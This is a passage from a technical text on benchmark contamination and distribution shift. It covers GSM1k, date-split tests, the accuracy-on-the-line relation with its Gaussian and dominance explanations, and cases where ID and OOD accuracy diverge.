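One way to remove memorised items is to write a new version of the test. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) did this for GSM8K in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. Following the example of the ImageNet replication, they commissioned GSM1k, a set of 1,205 new problems in the style of GSM8K, all written by people without help from a language model. They matched the two sets on the estimated number of solution steps and the size of the answers, and kept the new problems private.

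They checked the match in three ways:

- Nineteen people saw four GSM8K problems and one new one and tried to pick out the new one. They succeeded 21.8% of the time, where guessing would give 20%.
- Fourteen people solved as many problems as they could in 15 minutes. They averaged 4.1 from GSM8K and 4.4 from GSM1k.
- Two language models from before GSM8K's publication scored about the same on both.

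The largest drops in accuracy on GSM1k were about 8 points. Nearly every model in the Phi and Mistral families did worse on the new problems, while the leading models of the time, from the GPT, Claude and Gemini families, showed little or no drop. If GSM1k were simply harder, the leading models should have lost accuracy too, so the drops probably have to do with how particular models were trained.

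Memorisation probably explains part of the drop. Models that gave a higher probability to the exact text of GSM8K tended to have larger drops, with a rank correlation of 0.6. But *Excess Separability* (2026) points out that such a gap could also come from imperfect matching of the test sets, or from a model having adapted to GSM8K's style without storing its questions. Adapting to the style is closer to a distribution shift than to memorisation.

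A model that shows no drop may still have seen the test. Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a drop, and it seems unlikely that the company cleaned the training data for that model alone. Zhang and colleagues therefore suspect that a strong enough model learns to do the arithmetic whether or not it has seen the answers. Weaker models could also do much of it. Phi-2, for example, lost 6 points but still solved more than half of the new problems.

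These results cover models available up to July 2024. Anyone repeating the test with current models would have to account for the new problems no longer being private, since Zhang and colleagues committed to publishing them by June 2025.

### Questions from before and after the cutoff

Date-split tests use existing questions, so the evaluator doesn't have to write matched ones. The evaluator compares a model's accuracy on questions from before its training cutoff with its accuracy on later ones, which it can't have memorised.

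The raw differences can be large. *Perish or Flourish?* (2026) found that GPT-4o solved 52.0% of Java programming tasks from before its cutoff and 32.8% of those from after it. In *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026), models were more accurate on forecasting questions whose outcomes were known before the model's cutoff, by 5 points for GPT-5.4 Mini and 26 points for Claude Sonnet. Claude Opus fell from second place to ninth when questions that any of the models might have seen were left out.

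Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, show why a drop in scores after a model's training cutoff is hard to interpret. They scored five leading models only on forecasting questions settled at least 30 days after each model's cutoff, so that no answer could have been in the training data. Four of the five still did better on the older half of the questions. A model's training data is a better guide to the world shortly after the cutoff than a year later, so scores fall through natural shift over time. Comparing scores before and after the cutoff therefore mixes this loss with the effect of leaked answers, and Zhang and Stadie prove that no amount of extra data of the same kind would separate the two.

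Their remedy relies on timing. Knowledge goes stale gradually, whereas memorisation of outcomes stops at the cutoff. They therefore look for a sudden jump at that date, measured against control models $c$ that have no cutoff there:

$$J = (s_m - s_c)_{\text{before}} - (s_m - s_c)_{\text{after}},$$

where $s_m$ is the score of the model under test. If the later questions are harder for everyone, the difference cancels out. On LiveCodeBench, a collection of dated programming problems, GPT-4o had a jump of 9.0 points at its October 2023 cutoff and Claude 3.5 Sonnet one of 9.5 points at its April 2024 cutoff. Neither had a significant jump at any of the other dates tested.

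The evidence is weaker for newer models. Zhang and Stadie tested DeepSeek-V3.1, Kimi-K2.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, all with cutoffs in 2025, on forecasting questions. They found no significant jump at any model's own cutoff when the controls came from other companies. When they instead compared GPT-5.5 with forecasts that earlier GPT models had made in real time, they found a significant jump of 0.078, on a scale based on the squared error of the forecast probabilities. A model they had deliberately trained on documents that revealed the outcomes had a jump of 0.052. The method could miss effects smaller than about 0.05 to 0.11, so the other models may have memorised some answers too.

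Other date-split tests of recent models also found no clear break. *InteractBench* (2026) reports no sudden fall on later programming problems for Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and three other models. But it averages over all problems released after a given year, which would blur a break at one date. In *ORQA* (2026), a test of professional knowledge, 14 of 15 models did at least as well on questions from after their cutoff, but GPT-5.4 had only three such questions.

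Accuracy can also fall for reasons unrelated to memorization. *Token Budget Saturation and Mechanistic Early Detection of Reasoning Non-Convergence* (2026) reports that a reasoning model solved 58.5% of problems from the 1983 to 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, but 36.7% of the 30 problems from 2025, after its training cutoff. On the 2025 problems, the model was right every time it finished its reasoning, but it finished much less often than on the earlier ones, possibly because the 2025 problems were harder. With only 30 problems, the 2025 score has a margin of error of about 17 points.

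Date splits are also becoming harder to use. *Beyond Passing Tests* notes that only a few months of tasks are certain to be new, because the newest cutoffs are in mid-2026.

### Repeated tries and close variants

A third design changes the details of a question but not the task. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) contains 136 simple questions, each with three variants that change names, the order of clauses or the layout of a picture. More than half of the 544 prompts include an image. The study ran every prompt six times on each of 18 models.

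The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. When a model had to be right on all four versions of a question, four times each, the average fell to 86%. The best, GPT-6.2 Astra, went from 97.8% to 92.4%.

That fall of about 11 points is not a loss from distribution shift. An ordinary image classifier gives the same answer each time it sees the same image, but a language model picks its words partly at random, so it can be right once and wrong the next time. Nothing about the data changes between the two tries. Requiring 16 correct answers in a row lowers any score below 100%, just as the strict scoring of neighbouring video frames did. If each answer had an independent 97% chance of being right, a model would get all 16 right only 61% of the time:

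$$0.97^{16} \approx 0.61.$$

The real figure is higher because a model's mistakes cluster on a few prompts. The repeated tries measure consistency, which matters a lot for automating a task but is separate from robustness to new data.

Comparing the original questions with their variants tests for something like a distribution shift. For the 12 best models, the share of prompts answered correctly on all four tries differed by at most 4.5 points between originals and variants. Gemini 4 Carbon got 95.6% on the originals and 93.2% on the variants. When a model failed at least one version in a group of four, the original was the most-failed version about a quarter of the time, as chance would predict. Small changes in wording or layout therefore had little effect on these models' accuracy on average, although almost all models failed particular variants. Fifteen of the 18 models failed the same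 version of one spatial puzzle.

Both versions were new, so the comparison by Kelly and colleagues can't show how much earlier exposure to a public test raises a model's score. Some mistakes suggest such an effect. In 8% of the wrong answers, the model solved a well-known puzzle instead of the altered one it was given, or accepted a false premise.

The team kept only prompts that at least one earlier model had failed, so the error rates don't apply to everyday questions. People got 90.8% of the original questions right on a single try, without tools. The models' remaining mistakes mostly involve images. On text-only groups, the nine best models got all 16 answers right 83% to 97% of the time.

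### What sets the relation between losses on different texts

Researchers who train their own models know what is in the training data. In *LLMs on the Line*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) used more than 6,000 language model checkpoints saved during training to find out what determines how well a model does on one source of text, given how well it does on another.

They measured loss instead of accuracy. A model's loss on a text is low if it gave a high probability to the words that actually came next. For test questions, they counted only the loss on the correct answer. With $L_x$ and $L_y$ as a model's losses on two datasets, the results generally follow a curve called a shifted power law:

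$$L_y \approx K\,(L_x - E_x)^{\kappa} + E_y.$$

$E_x$ and $E_y$ are the lowest losses that a model trained on this text could reach on each dataset, and $K$ and $\kappa$ are fitted to the results. As a model trains, it moves down its curve. A change in the recipe that makes the model generalise differently would put it on a new curve.

Changing the training text had the largest effect. Switching between two very different designs, the transformer Llama and the state-space model Mamba, barely mattered. Model size, the length of text a model reads at once and the optimisation settings had little or no effect, and the method for splitting text into units (tokens) made a minor difference. The table compares models of about 420 million parameters after training on 8 billion tokens.

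| Training text | Design | Average loss, five general text collections | Average loss, five sets of test questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | Mamba | 3.63 | 3.88 |
| FineWeb-Edu | Llama | 3.58 | 4.04 |
| C4 | Mamba | 3.61 | 4.75 |
| C4 | Llama | 3.58 | 4.78 |
| The Pile, without copyrighted text | Mamba | 3.41 | 4.70 |
| The Pile, without copyrighted text | Llama | 3.41 | 4.68 |

The models trained on C4, a general web crawl, do as well on general text as those trained on FineWeb-Edu, a set of web pages selected for educational value, but worse overall on the test questions. Most of that difference comes from MMLU, a collection of exam questions, which educational pages presumably resemble. On two of the other four tests, the C4 models do slightly better. Using FineWeb-Edu therefore brings the training data closer to one of the tests but doesn't make a model more robust in general.

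This agrees with the ImageNet comparison of Taori and colleagues, where the exceptions to the common trend were mostly networks trained on more data. The language models here were small, and loss doesn't translate directly into accuracy. One Mamba model, for example, followed the curve on science questions, but its answers were no better than guesses. Still, the result suggests that two models trained on the same text that do equally well on one source will perform similarly on another, even if their designs differ.

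### Where drops remain

The strongest models now lose very little accuracy on new questions of a familiar kind. This was already true of arithmetic in 2024 and holds for the simple variants of 2026. The drops of 14 and 17 points on Reddit posts and reviews were measured on systems from 2020 and earlier, and there is no reason to assume that models trained on much of the web still have them.

MaxxBench, which Lo and Lo introduced in 2026, tests models on longer tasks. It takes 89 programming tasks from an existing test, DeepSWE, and changes the requirements or the starting code, for example by asking for lowercase filenames. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports a rerun with two recent models. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash fell from 75.8% on the original tasks to 62.5% on the modified ones, and Kimi-K3.1-Pro from 83.8% to 68.0%.

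Some of this drop may be due to memorization. In 9 of 63 cases on a separate set of tasks, Kimi-K3.1-Pro stated requirements that were in the hidden tests but not in its instructions, while its predecessor did so in one. But an added requirement can also make a task harder for a programmer who has never seen the original. Separating the two effects would require a model known not to have trained on DeepSWE, as Zhang and colleagues did for GSM8K by using models that predate it.

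## The linear relation between standard and shifted accuracy

Networks that did better on the original ImageNet test nearly always did better on ImageNetV2 too. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller and colleagues investigated how general this pattern is and found that, for many kinds of shift, OOD accuracy is almost a linear function of ID accuracy once both are on a suitable scale. They called this relation accuracy on the line. Where it holds, ID accuracy alone explains most of the differences in OOD accuracy between models, and a model can have a small gap between the two accuracies without being unusually robust.

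### Many models, two tests

Miller and colleagues train many models on data from one source, varying the architecture, training method, amount of data and random starting point. They test each model on new data from that source and on data from a second source. Then they plot each model as a point, with ID accuracy on the horizontal axis and OOD accuracy on the vertical axis, and fit a straight line. In total they trained about 3,000 models and ran about 100,000 tests, many of them on versions saved during training. The models include older methods such as nearest neighbours, which gives an image the label of the training images most similar to it.

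Both axes use the probit scale. Let $\Phi(z)$ be the share of a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 that lies below $z$. The probit scale replaces an accuracy with the $z$ that produces it, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 97.7% becomes 2. The step from 95% to 99% is nearly twice as long as the step from 90% to 95%. The fitted line is

$$\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{OOD}}) = a\,\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{ID}}) + b,$$

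with slope $a$ and intercept $b$.

On ordinary axes, a straight line can't hold over the whole range, because accuracy can't go below 0% or above 100%. The line that Recht and colleagues fitted to raw CIFAR-10 scores would give a classifier with 40% ID accuracy an OOD accuracy of −5%. A line fitted on the probit scale always predicts an accuracy between 0% and 100%. It also fits better, raising $R^2$ (the share of the variation between models that the line accounts for) from 0.98 to almost 1 on ImageNetV2 and on CIFAR-10.2, a second rebuilt version of the CIFAR-10 test. The logit scale works about as well.

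| Training data | Shifted test | Models | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | 219 | 0.996 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.1 | 1,060 | 0.995 |
| CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10, ImageNet pictures of the same classes | 949 | 0.991 |
| Satellite images | Later years, worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
| Computer-rendered objects | New background textures | 39 | 0.975 |
| Wildlife photographs, after pretraining on ImageNet | New cameras | 66 | 0.881 |
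| Wildlife photographs only | New cameras | 63 | 0.536 |

The task for the rendered objects is to work out each object's position and orientation. The wildlife rows use macro F1 instead of accuracy. Measurement noise may partly explain their weaker fit, because many species appear in ten or fewer test photographs and one mistake can change the score for such a species a lot.

A high $R^2$ is easier to reach when the models differ widely in accuracy. The ImageNet collection includes networks trained only briefly or on part of the data, as well as a few very weak older methods. Because the accuracies span so much of the scale, a scatter of a point or so around the line barely lowers $R^2$. The value of 0.996 is therefore evidence that the trend holds from weak models to strong ones, but not that the line can distinguish between two models half a point apart.

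### What moves a model along the line

Published networks might fall on the same line because their designers made similar choices. To check this, Miller and colleagues varied those choices. For CIFAR-10, they trained ResNets with 18 to 101 layers and learning rates from 0.00001 to 10. They tested the networks after each of 350 passes through the training data and repeated the training on subsets of 1,000 to 40,000 of the 50,000 images. They also varied two simpler methods, including a linear classifier that worked directly on pixels.

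Each change altered accuracy, often by a lot, but the models stayed on the line already fitted for CIFAR-10.2, with an $R^2$ of 0.99. A network whose training is stopped early does worse on both tests, and its OOD accuracy is about the same as that of a fully trained model with the same ID accuracy. The satellite data gave the same result with subsets of 1,000 to 50,000 images, with an $R^2$ above 0.99 for average accuracy and above 0.91 for the worst region.

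Collecting more data from the same source and using a better architecture therefore both help under these shifts, raising OOD accuracy by the amount that the gain in ID accuracy predicts. Pretraining on a different source is the main candidate for raising it by more than that. The one exception among the ordinary settings was in the wildlife data, where a penalty on large weights during fine-tuning seemed to move networks pretrained on ImageNet above the line, although the best models on both tests didn't use it.

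Miller and colleagues conjecture that, for shifts such as the one from ImageNet to ImageNetV2, every model trained in the ordinary way on the original source has an OOD accuracy within one percentage point of the fitted curve. Their experiments support this but can't prove it, because someone could train a new kind of model that falls outside that range.

### What the classical bound leaves open

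Some networks lost 14 points of accuracy on ImageNetV2, so the distance $d$ in the classical bound introduced at the start must be at least 0.14. For a network with 80% ID accuracy, the bound then allows any OOD accuracy from 66% to 94%, or a wider range if $d$ is larger. The fitted line predicts an OOD accuracy of about 69% for such a network, and the accuracy of ordinary networks rarely differs from the line's prediction by much more than a point.

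The bound is correct, but it can give a precise prediction only when standard and shifted accuracy are nearly equal. In the experiments they are far apart, yet standard accuracy still predicts shifted accuracy. Explaining this requires assumptions about how the data change or how models make mistakes, and researchers have tried both.

### A shift between two Gaussian clouds

Miller and colleagues proved the linear relation in a simple constructed case. The case has two equally common classes, labelled $y = 1$ and $y = -1$. An input $x$ is a list of $d$ numbers (here $d$ is a dimension, no longer a distance). Inputs of the first class scatter around a centre $\mu$ and inputs of the second around $-\mu$, with independent normal noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ in every coordinate. A linear classifier with a list of weights $\theta$ predicts the sign of $\theta^\top x$.

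The classifier is right if $y\,\theta^\top x$ is positive. That quantity is normally distributed with mean $\theta^\top\mu$ and standard deviation $\lVert\theta\rVert\sigma$, so the probability of a right answer is

$$\mathrm{acc}_{\text{ID}}(\theta) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\theta^\top \mu}{\lVert\theta\rVert\,\sigma}\right).$$

Taking $\Phi^{-1}$ of both sides leaves the fraction in the brackets, so in this setting the classifier's probit accuracy is its signal-to-noise ratio.

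The shift changes the centres and the noise:

$$\mu' = \alpha\mu + \beta\Delta, \qquad \sigma' = \gamma\sigma.$$

A factor $\alpha$ below 1 brings the class centres closer together, as might happen if the telltale features are fainter in the new data. A factor $\gamma$ above 1 makes the data noisier. $\Delta$ is a vector of length 1 in a random direction, and $\beta$ sets how far the centres move that way. Putting the new values into the same formula gives

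$$\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{OOD}}) = \frac{\theta^\top\mu'}{\lVert\theta\rVert\,\sigma'} = \frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{ID}}) + \frac{\beta}{\gamma\sigma}\cdot\frac{\theta^\top\Delta}{\lVert\theta\rVert}.$$

The slope $\alpha/\gamma$ depends only on the shift, so it is the same for every linear classifier, whatever its training. Only the last term differs between classifiers. It contains the cosine of the angle between the classifier's weights and the shift direction. If the weights come only from the original data, they are independent of $\Delta$, and two independent directions in a space with many dimensions are almost always close to perpendicular. The probability that the cosine exceeds $z$ in size is at most $2e^{-dz^2/2}$. Setting this equal to a small probability $\delta$ and solving for $z$ yields the theorem. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

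$$\left|\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{OOD}}) - \frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{ID}})\right| \le \frac{\beta}{\gamma\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2/\delta)}{d}}.$$

On the probit scale, the error is inversely proportional to the square root of the dimension, so four times as many dimensions would halve it. Miller and colleagues simulated the case with $d = 100{,}000$, $\alpha = 0.7$, $\beta = 0.5$, $\gamma = 1$ and $\sigma \approx 0.03$. With these values, the right-hand side is about 0.14 for a probability of 95%, so a classifier with 90% ID accuracy would have between 78% and 85% OOD accuracy. In the simulation, nearest neighbours and random forests (which combine many decision trees) followed the same line, although the theorem covers only linear classifiers.

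The linear relation requires $\theta$ and $\Delta$ to be independent. A model would move off the line if an adversary who knew its weights chose a shift pointing directly against them, or if training data that resembled the new source tilted the weights towards the shift.

Real lines also differ from the Gaussian one in their intercepts. According to the theorem, the line passes through 50% accuracy on both axes, so its intercept is zero. Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, fitted a line to 50 networks on ImageNetV2 and found a slope of 0.946 and an intercept of −0.309. For satellite images, the slope was 0.952 and the intercept was −0.163. In both cases the slope is close to 1 and most of the loss comes from the intercept.

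A model that Recht and colleagues proposed for their ImageNet results does produce an intercept. Every image has a hardness $h$, every classifier has a skill $s$, and the chance of a right answer is $\Phi(s-h)$. If hardness is normally distributed with mean $m$ and variance $\tau^2$, accuracy works out as

$$\mathrm{acc} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{s-m}{\sqrt{1+\tau^2}}\right).$$

A new test set with a higher mean hardness lowers every classifier's probit accuracy by the same amount, so the line has a negative intercept. This is consistent with the finding that ImageNetV2 contains more images that crowd workers hesitate over. But nobody has measured $h$ independently of the classifiers' mistakes, and Miller and colleagues point out that it is unclear what hardness corresponds to. Neither model predicts which real shifts will produce a linear relation.

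### A smaller gap with no gain in robustness

The Gaussian case with a slope of 0.7 shows how misleading the gap and the error ratio can be. The figures below omit the small error term.

| ID accuracy | OOD accuracy | Accuracy gap | Error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 64.3% | 5.7 | 1.2 |
| 90% | 81.5% | 8.5 | 1.9 |
| 95% | 87.5% | 7.5 | 2.5 |
| 99% | 94.8% | 4.2 | 5.2 |

For the second row, the probit of 90% is 1.28, and 0.7 times that is 0.90, which corresponds to 81.5%. The other rows are calculated the same way.

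All four classifiers lie exactly on the line, so each has an effective robustness of zero. Replacing the 90% classifier with the 99% one roughly halves the gap between standard and shifted accuracy, from 8.5 points to 4.2, but raises the ratio of shifted errors to standard errors from 1.9 to 5.2. The smaller gap could suggest that robustness improved, and the higher ratio that it worsened, but effective robustness did not change. The gap doesn't consistently track accuracy either, because on this line it grows until ID accuracy reaches about 88% and then shrinks.

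The new classifier is still much better to use, with about 5 errors per hundred inputs under shift instead of 18.

The fitted ImageNetV2 line has the same effect, but weaker. On this line, a network with 70% ID accuracy has 57.4% OOD accuracy, and one with 85% has 74.9%. The gap falls from 12.6 to 10.1 points, while the error ratio rises from 1.4 to 1.7. Between these two networks, OOD accuracy rises by 17.5 points and ID accuracy by 15. This is why Recht and colleagues found a slope above 1 on ordinary axes even though the slope on the probit scale is below 1. A fixed loss on the probit scale corresponds to more percentage points in the middle of the range than near the top.

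The Gaussian case also shows how making a model worse can lift it above the line. Replacing half of the answers of the 99% classifier from the table with coin flips lowers its ID accuracy to 74.5% and its OOD accuracy to 72.4%. The line predicts an OOD accuracy of only 67.8% at that ID accuracy, so the degraded classifier has an effective robustness of +4.6 points. Miller and colleagues use this kind of mixture to show that models off the line must exist. They knew of no useful model trained only on the original data that departed substantially from the ImageNetV2 or satellite line.

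### Models that fail on the same images

Mania and Sra (2020), in *Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?*, start from the models' mistakes, without assuming bell curves. Suppose three networks are 60%, 70% and 80% accurate, and each correctly classifies every image that a weaker one does. Then all three are right on 60% of the test images, only the better two on another 10%, only the best on a further 10%, and none on the remaining 20%.

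A new test set changes the size of these layers. If the two middle layers shrink from 10% each to 8% each, each gain in ID accuracy comes with a gain in OOD accuracy 0.8 times as large, and the three networks lie on a straight line. If one layer shrinks much more than the other, the line bends. A linear trend therefore requires models that are nearly ordered in this way and a shift that changes the layers by similar factors.

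To check the ordering, Mania and Sra use what they call the dominance probability, the chance that a weaker model is right on an image that a stronger one gets wrong:

$$P(f_{\text{weak}} \text{ is right and } f_{\text{strong}} \text{ is wrong}).$$

If a model with 60% accuracy and a model with 70% accuracy made mistakes independently, the first would be right and the second wrong on 0.6 × 0.3 = 18% of images. Among 66 ImageNet networks, the share of images that only the less accurate network of a pair got right was below 9% for every pair and below 5% for 76% of pairs. It was smaller for networks further apart in accuracy. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) had already compared the 2,145 possible pairs of these networks. The share of images on which two networks were both right or both wrong was about 25 percentage points higher than it would be if their mistakes were independent.

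For the second condition, Mania and Sra measured how often each pattern of right and wrong answers among three networks occurred on the old and new images. Between ImageNet and ImageNetV2, the frequency of a pattern changed by a factor between 0.69 and 1.38, give or take less than one percentage point. If the networks are perfectly ordered, a shift of this size can move the 70% network at most 5.5 points off the line through the other two. If the dominance probability can be as high as 5%, the limit is 8.4 points.

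Neither condition is enough on its own. Perfectly ordered networks with 60%, 70% and 80% accuracy could score 50%, 90% and 90% after a large enough shift. If the networks' mistakes were independent instead, a shift no larger than the one to ImageNetV2 could change their accuracies to 64.6%, 57.3% and 82.6%, making the middle network the worst.

This account uses measurable quantities and explains why some line appears on ImageNetV2, but not why the line is so precise. The guarantee allows deviations of several points, while actual networks deviate by at most about one point on the probit scale. Mania and Sra suggest that the good probit fit may be a coincidence, since two straight segments on untransformed axes fit almost as well. Their conditions are also stricter than necessary. The guarantee is weak on CIFAR-10.1 because some rare patterns became far more common, yet the trend is as tight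 as on ImageNetV2.

Mania and Sra do not explain why the networks are so similar. One possible reason is shared training data, which would fit the finding of Mayilvahanan and colleagues that the training text largely determines how a language model's losses on different texts are related. Even removing duplicates from one training collection, The Pile, moved models to a slightly different curve.

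More recent models also often make similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 language models on multiple-choice questions with four options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen wrong answers at random. In a second collection of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more, but accurate models had highly correlated errors even when their companies and architectures differed. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) likewise found that mistakes become more similar as models become more capable.

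These studies measure something slightly different from the dominance probability, which is how often a weaker model succeeds where a stronger one fails, regardless of which wrong answer the stronger one gives. Some of the agreement may also come from questions whose recorded answer is wrong, since two good models would both be marked wrong on them. The results make it plausible that current language models meet the first of Mania and Sra's conditions, but they don't test the second, which concerns the shift.

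### From many models to one

For someone deploying a single model, the linear relation is most useful for choosing between candidates. If the expected shift is a kind that produces this relation, the candidate with the highest ID accuracy will probably also be the most accurate on the new data. This works well when candidates are several points apart, but scatter around the line can reverse the order of closer ones, as it did for PNASNet on ImageNetV2.

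Predicting the chosen model's OOD accuracy is harder because it requires knowing the slope and intercept of the line. We can't tell from ID accuracy alone whether a network with 80% will drop to 75% or to 50%. Estimating the slope and intercept requires labelled data from the new source, and anyone who has enough of that data can test the model directly.

Baek and colleagues estimate the line from unlabelled data. They take many pairs of networks and count how often the two networks give the same answer, first on the original data and then on the new data. On the probit scale, agreement on the new data is also a nearly linear function of agreement on the original data, and the agreement line nearly coincides with the accuracy line. For ImageNetV2, the agreement line has a slope of 0.972 and an intercept of −0.274. For a network with 80% ID accuracy, it predicts 70.7% accuracy on ImageNetV2,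 while the accuracy line predicts 68.7%.

Baek and colleagues report an average error of 2.1 points for this simple estimate on ImageNetV2 and 1.4 on satellite images. On the wildlife and tumour data, where accuracy follows a line loosely or not at all, the errors were 6.0 and 8.3 points. A refined version that also uses the chosen network's agreement with the others reduced these to 5.0 and 5.5. Agreement doesn't follow a clear line on those datasets either, which gives users some warning that the estimate may fail. The method works only for neural networks, because the two lines don't match for older methods such as random forests.

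A user with only one network can compare versions of it saved during training. In two tests of this, the refined estimate was off by 2.2 points on CIFAR-10.1 and 3.6 on ImageNetV2.

Each shift has its own line, and a model's position relative to one line is a poor guide to its position relative to another. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) tested OLMo2, an openly available language model, on judging whether one sentence follows from another. After removing the part of each OOD score that ID performance explains, the paper found no clear relation between results on different OOD tests. Similarly, the ImageNet networks trained with DeepAugment had a large effective robustness on drawings and toys but none on ImageNetV2. Beating the trend on one shifted dataset is therefore weak evidence of how a model will perform in the hospital or country where it will be used.

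For some shifts, the details of the shift predict shifted accuracy better than the model's ID score does. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026) studied cases in which the proportions of the labels change differently for each data source. Worst-group accuracy on the new data varied considerably between training runs and wasn't determined by worst-group accuracy on the original data, but it changed linearly with the parameter that describes the shift. The paper suggests testing a model at several simulated values of that parameter before deployment and fitting a line to the results to estimate its accuracy in use.

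## Where the linear relation breaks

In-distribution (ID) accuracy predicts out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy well only when the two are linearly related, and under some shifts they aren't. Models that are equally accurate on tissue slides from the hospitals they were trained on range from useless to excellent on slides from a new hospital. Under other shifts, OOD accuracy falls as ID accuracy rises. A linear relation can also hold for a whole test set even when the trend is reversed on most of its images.

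### Tumour slides from an unseen hospital

Miller and colleagues trained many networks and some simpler models on the WILDS tumour slides. Among models with 95% ID accuracy, OOD accuracy ranged from about 50%, which is no better than guessing, to 95%. Baek and colleagues fitted a line to at least 150 neural networks on this task and got an $R^2$ of 0.263, compared with 0.998 for satellite images.

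The spread remained when Miller and colleagues averaged each model over ten training runs, so random variation between runs doesn't explain it. Pretraining on ImageNet didn't tighten the relation. Strong data augmentation narrowed the spread a lot but didn't remove it, as one would expect if the models differ in how much they rely on stain colour.

The test set may also be effectively smaller than its tens of thousands of patches suggest, because they come from only ten slides, and patches from one slide share its colours and tissue. A model that can't handle one slide's stain may therefore misclassify many of its patches together. Miller and colleagues tried to reproduce the effect with CIFAR-10 by filling a dataset with altered copies of a few images. Doing this to the test set increased the variation in OOD accuracy far more than doing it to the training set. Some of the scatter on tumour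 slides may therefore come from the measurement, and a test on slides from many more patients might show a tighter relation.

### Noise that hurts some classifiers more than others

Random noise in the pixels of CIFAR-10 test images also breaks the line. This shift is synthetic, but it is useful because theory predicts when the line should return. In the Gaussian case of the previous section, every coordinate of the input varies by the same amount. Suppose instead that a covariance matrix $\Sigma$ describes how much each coordinate varies and how the coordinates vary together. A linear classifier with weights $\theta$ then has

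$$\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{ID}}) = \frac{\theta^\top\mu}{\sqrt{\theta^\top\Sigma\,\theta}}, \qquad \Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{OOD}}) = \frac{\theta^\top\mu}{\sqrt{\theta^\top\Sigma\,\theta + s^2\lVert\theta\rVert^2}},$$

where $s$ is the standard deviation of the noise added to each coordinate. The loss now depends on which features the classifier uses. For example, take two classifiers that each use a single feature.

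| | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Class centres of its feature | ±0.2 | ±2 |
| Standard deviation of its feature | 0.1 | 1 |
| ID accuracy | 97.7% | 97.7% |
| Accuracy with added noise of 0.2 on both features | 81.4% | 97.5% |
| Accuracy with added noise of twice each feature's own standard deviation | 81.4% | 81.4% |

Adding the same amount of noise to every feature obscures the faint feature that classifier A uses but barely affects the strong one that B uses. If the noise is instead proportional to each feature's existing variation, it lowers every classifier's probit accuracy by the same factor, so all classifiers stay on one line.

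Miller and colleagues tested this prediction on CIFAR-10. $R^2$ was 0.44 when they added the same amount of independent noise to every pixel, and 0.93 when the noise had the same covariance as the CIFAR-10 images. The theory doesn't cover every case, and they have no explanation for why the standard set of image corruptions gives tighter lines on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10.

### When higher ID accuracy goes with lower OOD accuracy

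In the noise example, ID accuracy says little about OOD accuracy. With a spurious correlation, it can be actively misleading. Suppose a classifier adds up two features, one from the animal in a photograph and one from the background, with weight 1 on the animal and weight $w$ on the background. Both features have class centres at ±1 and a standard deviation of 1, and in the new data the backgrounds are swapped. Then

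$$\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{ID}}) = \frac{1+w}{\sqrt{1+w^2}}, \qquad \Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{OOD}}) = \frac{1-w}{\sqrt{1+w^2}}.$$

| Weight on the background | ID accuracy | OOD accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84.1% | 84.1% |
| 0.5 | 91.0% | 67.3% |
| 1 | 92.1% | 50.0% |

Ordinary training looks for the highest ID accuracy and so ends up near the bottom row.

Researchers had rarely seen this pattern in real data, and many took its absence as a sign that real shifts are mild. In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Lin and colleagues (2023) argue that earlier studies covered too narrow a selection of models. They took ten networks that the makers of the tumour benchmark had trained from different random starting points, and retrained only the last layer of each, for one to ten passes with ten random seeds. Among the 100 resulting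 versions of each network, higher ID accuracy usually went with lower OOD accuracy, although the ID differences were small.

To get a wider range, they trained 24 last layers at a time with a penalty for being alike:

$$L = L_{\text{classification}} + \lambda \sum_{x}\sum_{i<j} \nabla g_i(h)\cdot\nabla g_j(h).$$

Here $h$ is the frozen network's features for the training image $x$, and the gradient $\nabla g_i(h)$ shows which of those features classifier $i$ responds to. The penalty pushes the classifiers to use different features. Across these more varied models, OOD accuracy rose with ID accuracy up to a point and then fell.

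The pattern is easy to miss. When Teney and colleagues plotted all ten networks together, using only the ordinary classifiers trained for ten passes, the points formed a vertical band much like one Wenzel and colleagues had reported in a large earlier study. The differences in OOD accuracy between networks are large enough to obscure the trend within each one.

Teney and colleagues found inverse relations on four of five further datasets. One task was to sort abstracts of scientific preprints into 172 categories, with test abstracts from a different period. Within a training run, the epoch with the best ID accuracy did not have the best OOD accuracy. Another dataset, Waterbirds, was constructed by pairing two kinds of bird with two kinds of background, and models are scored on whichever of the four combinations they handle worst.

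These results show that inverse relations can occur outside artificial worst cases. They are less useful for choosing a model, because most of the tumour classifiers came from a method designed to make them differ. Teney and colleagues also acknowledge that nobody has a reliable way to pick out the ones with high OOD accuracy. Someone comparing ordinary networks on tumour slides would mostly find that ID accuracy is of very little use for predicting OOD accuracy.

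### Memorised label errors

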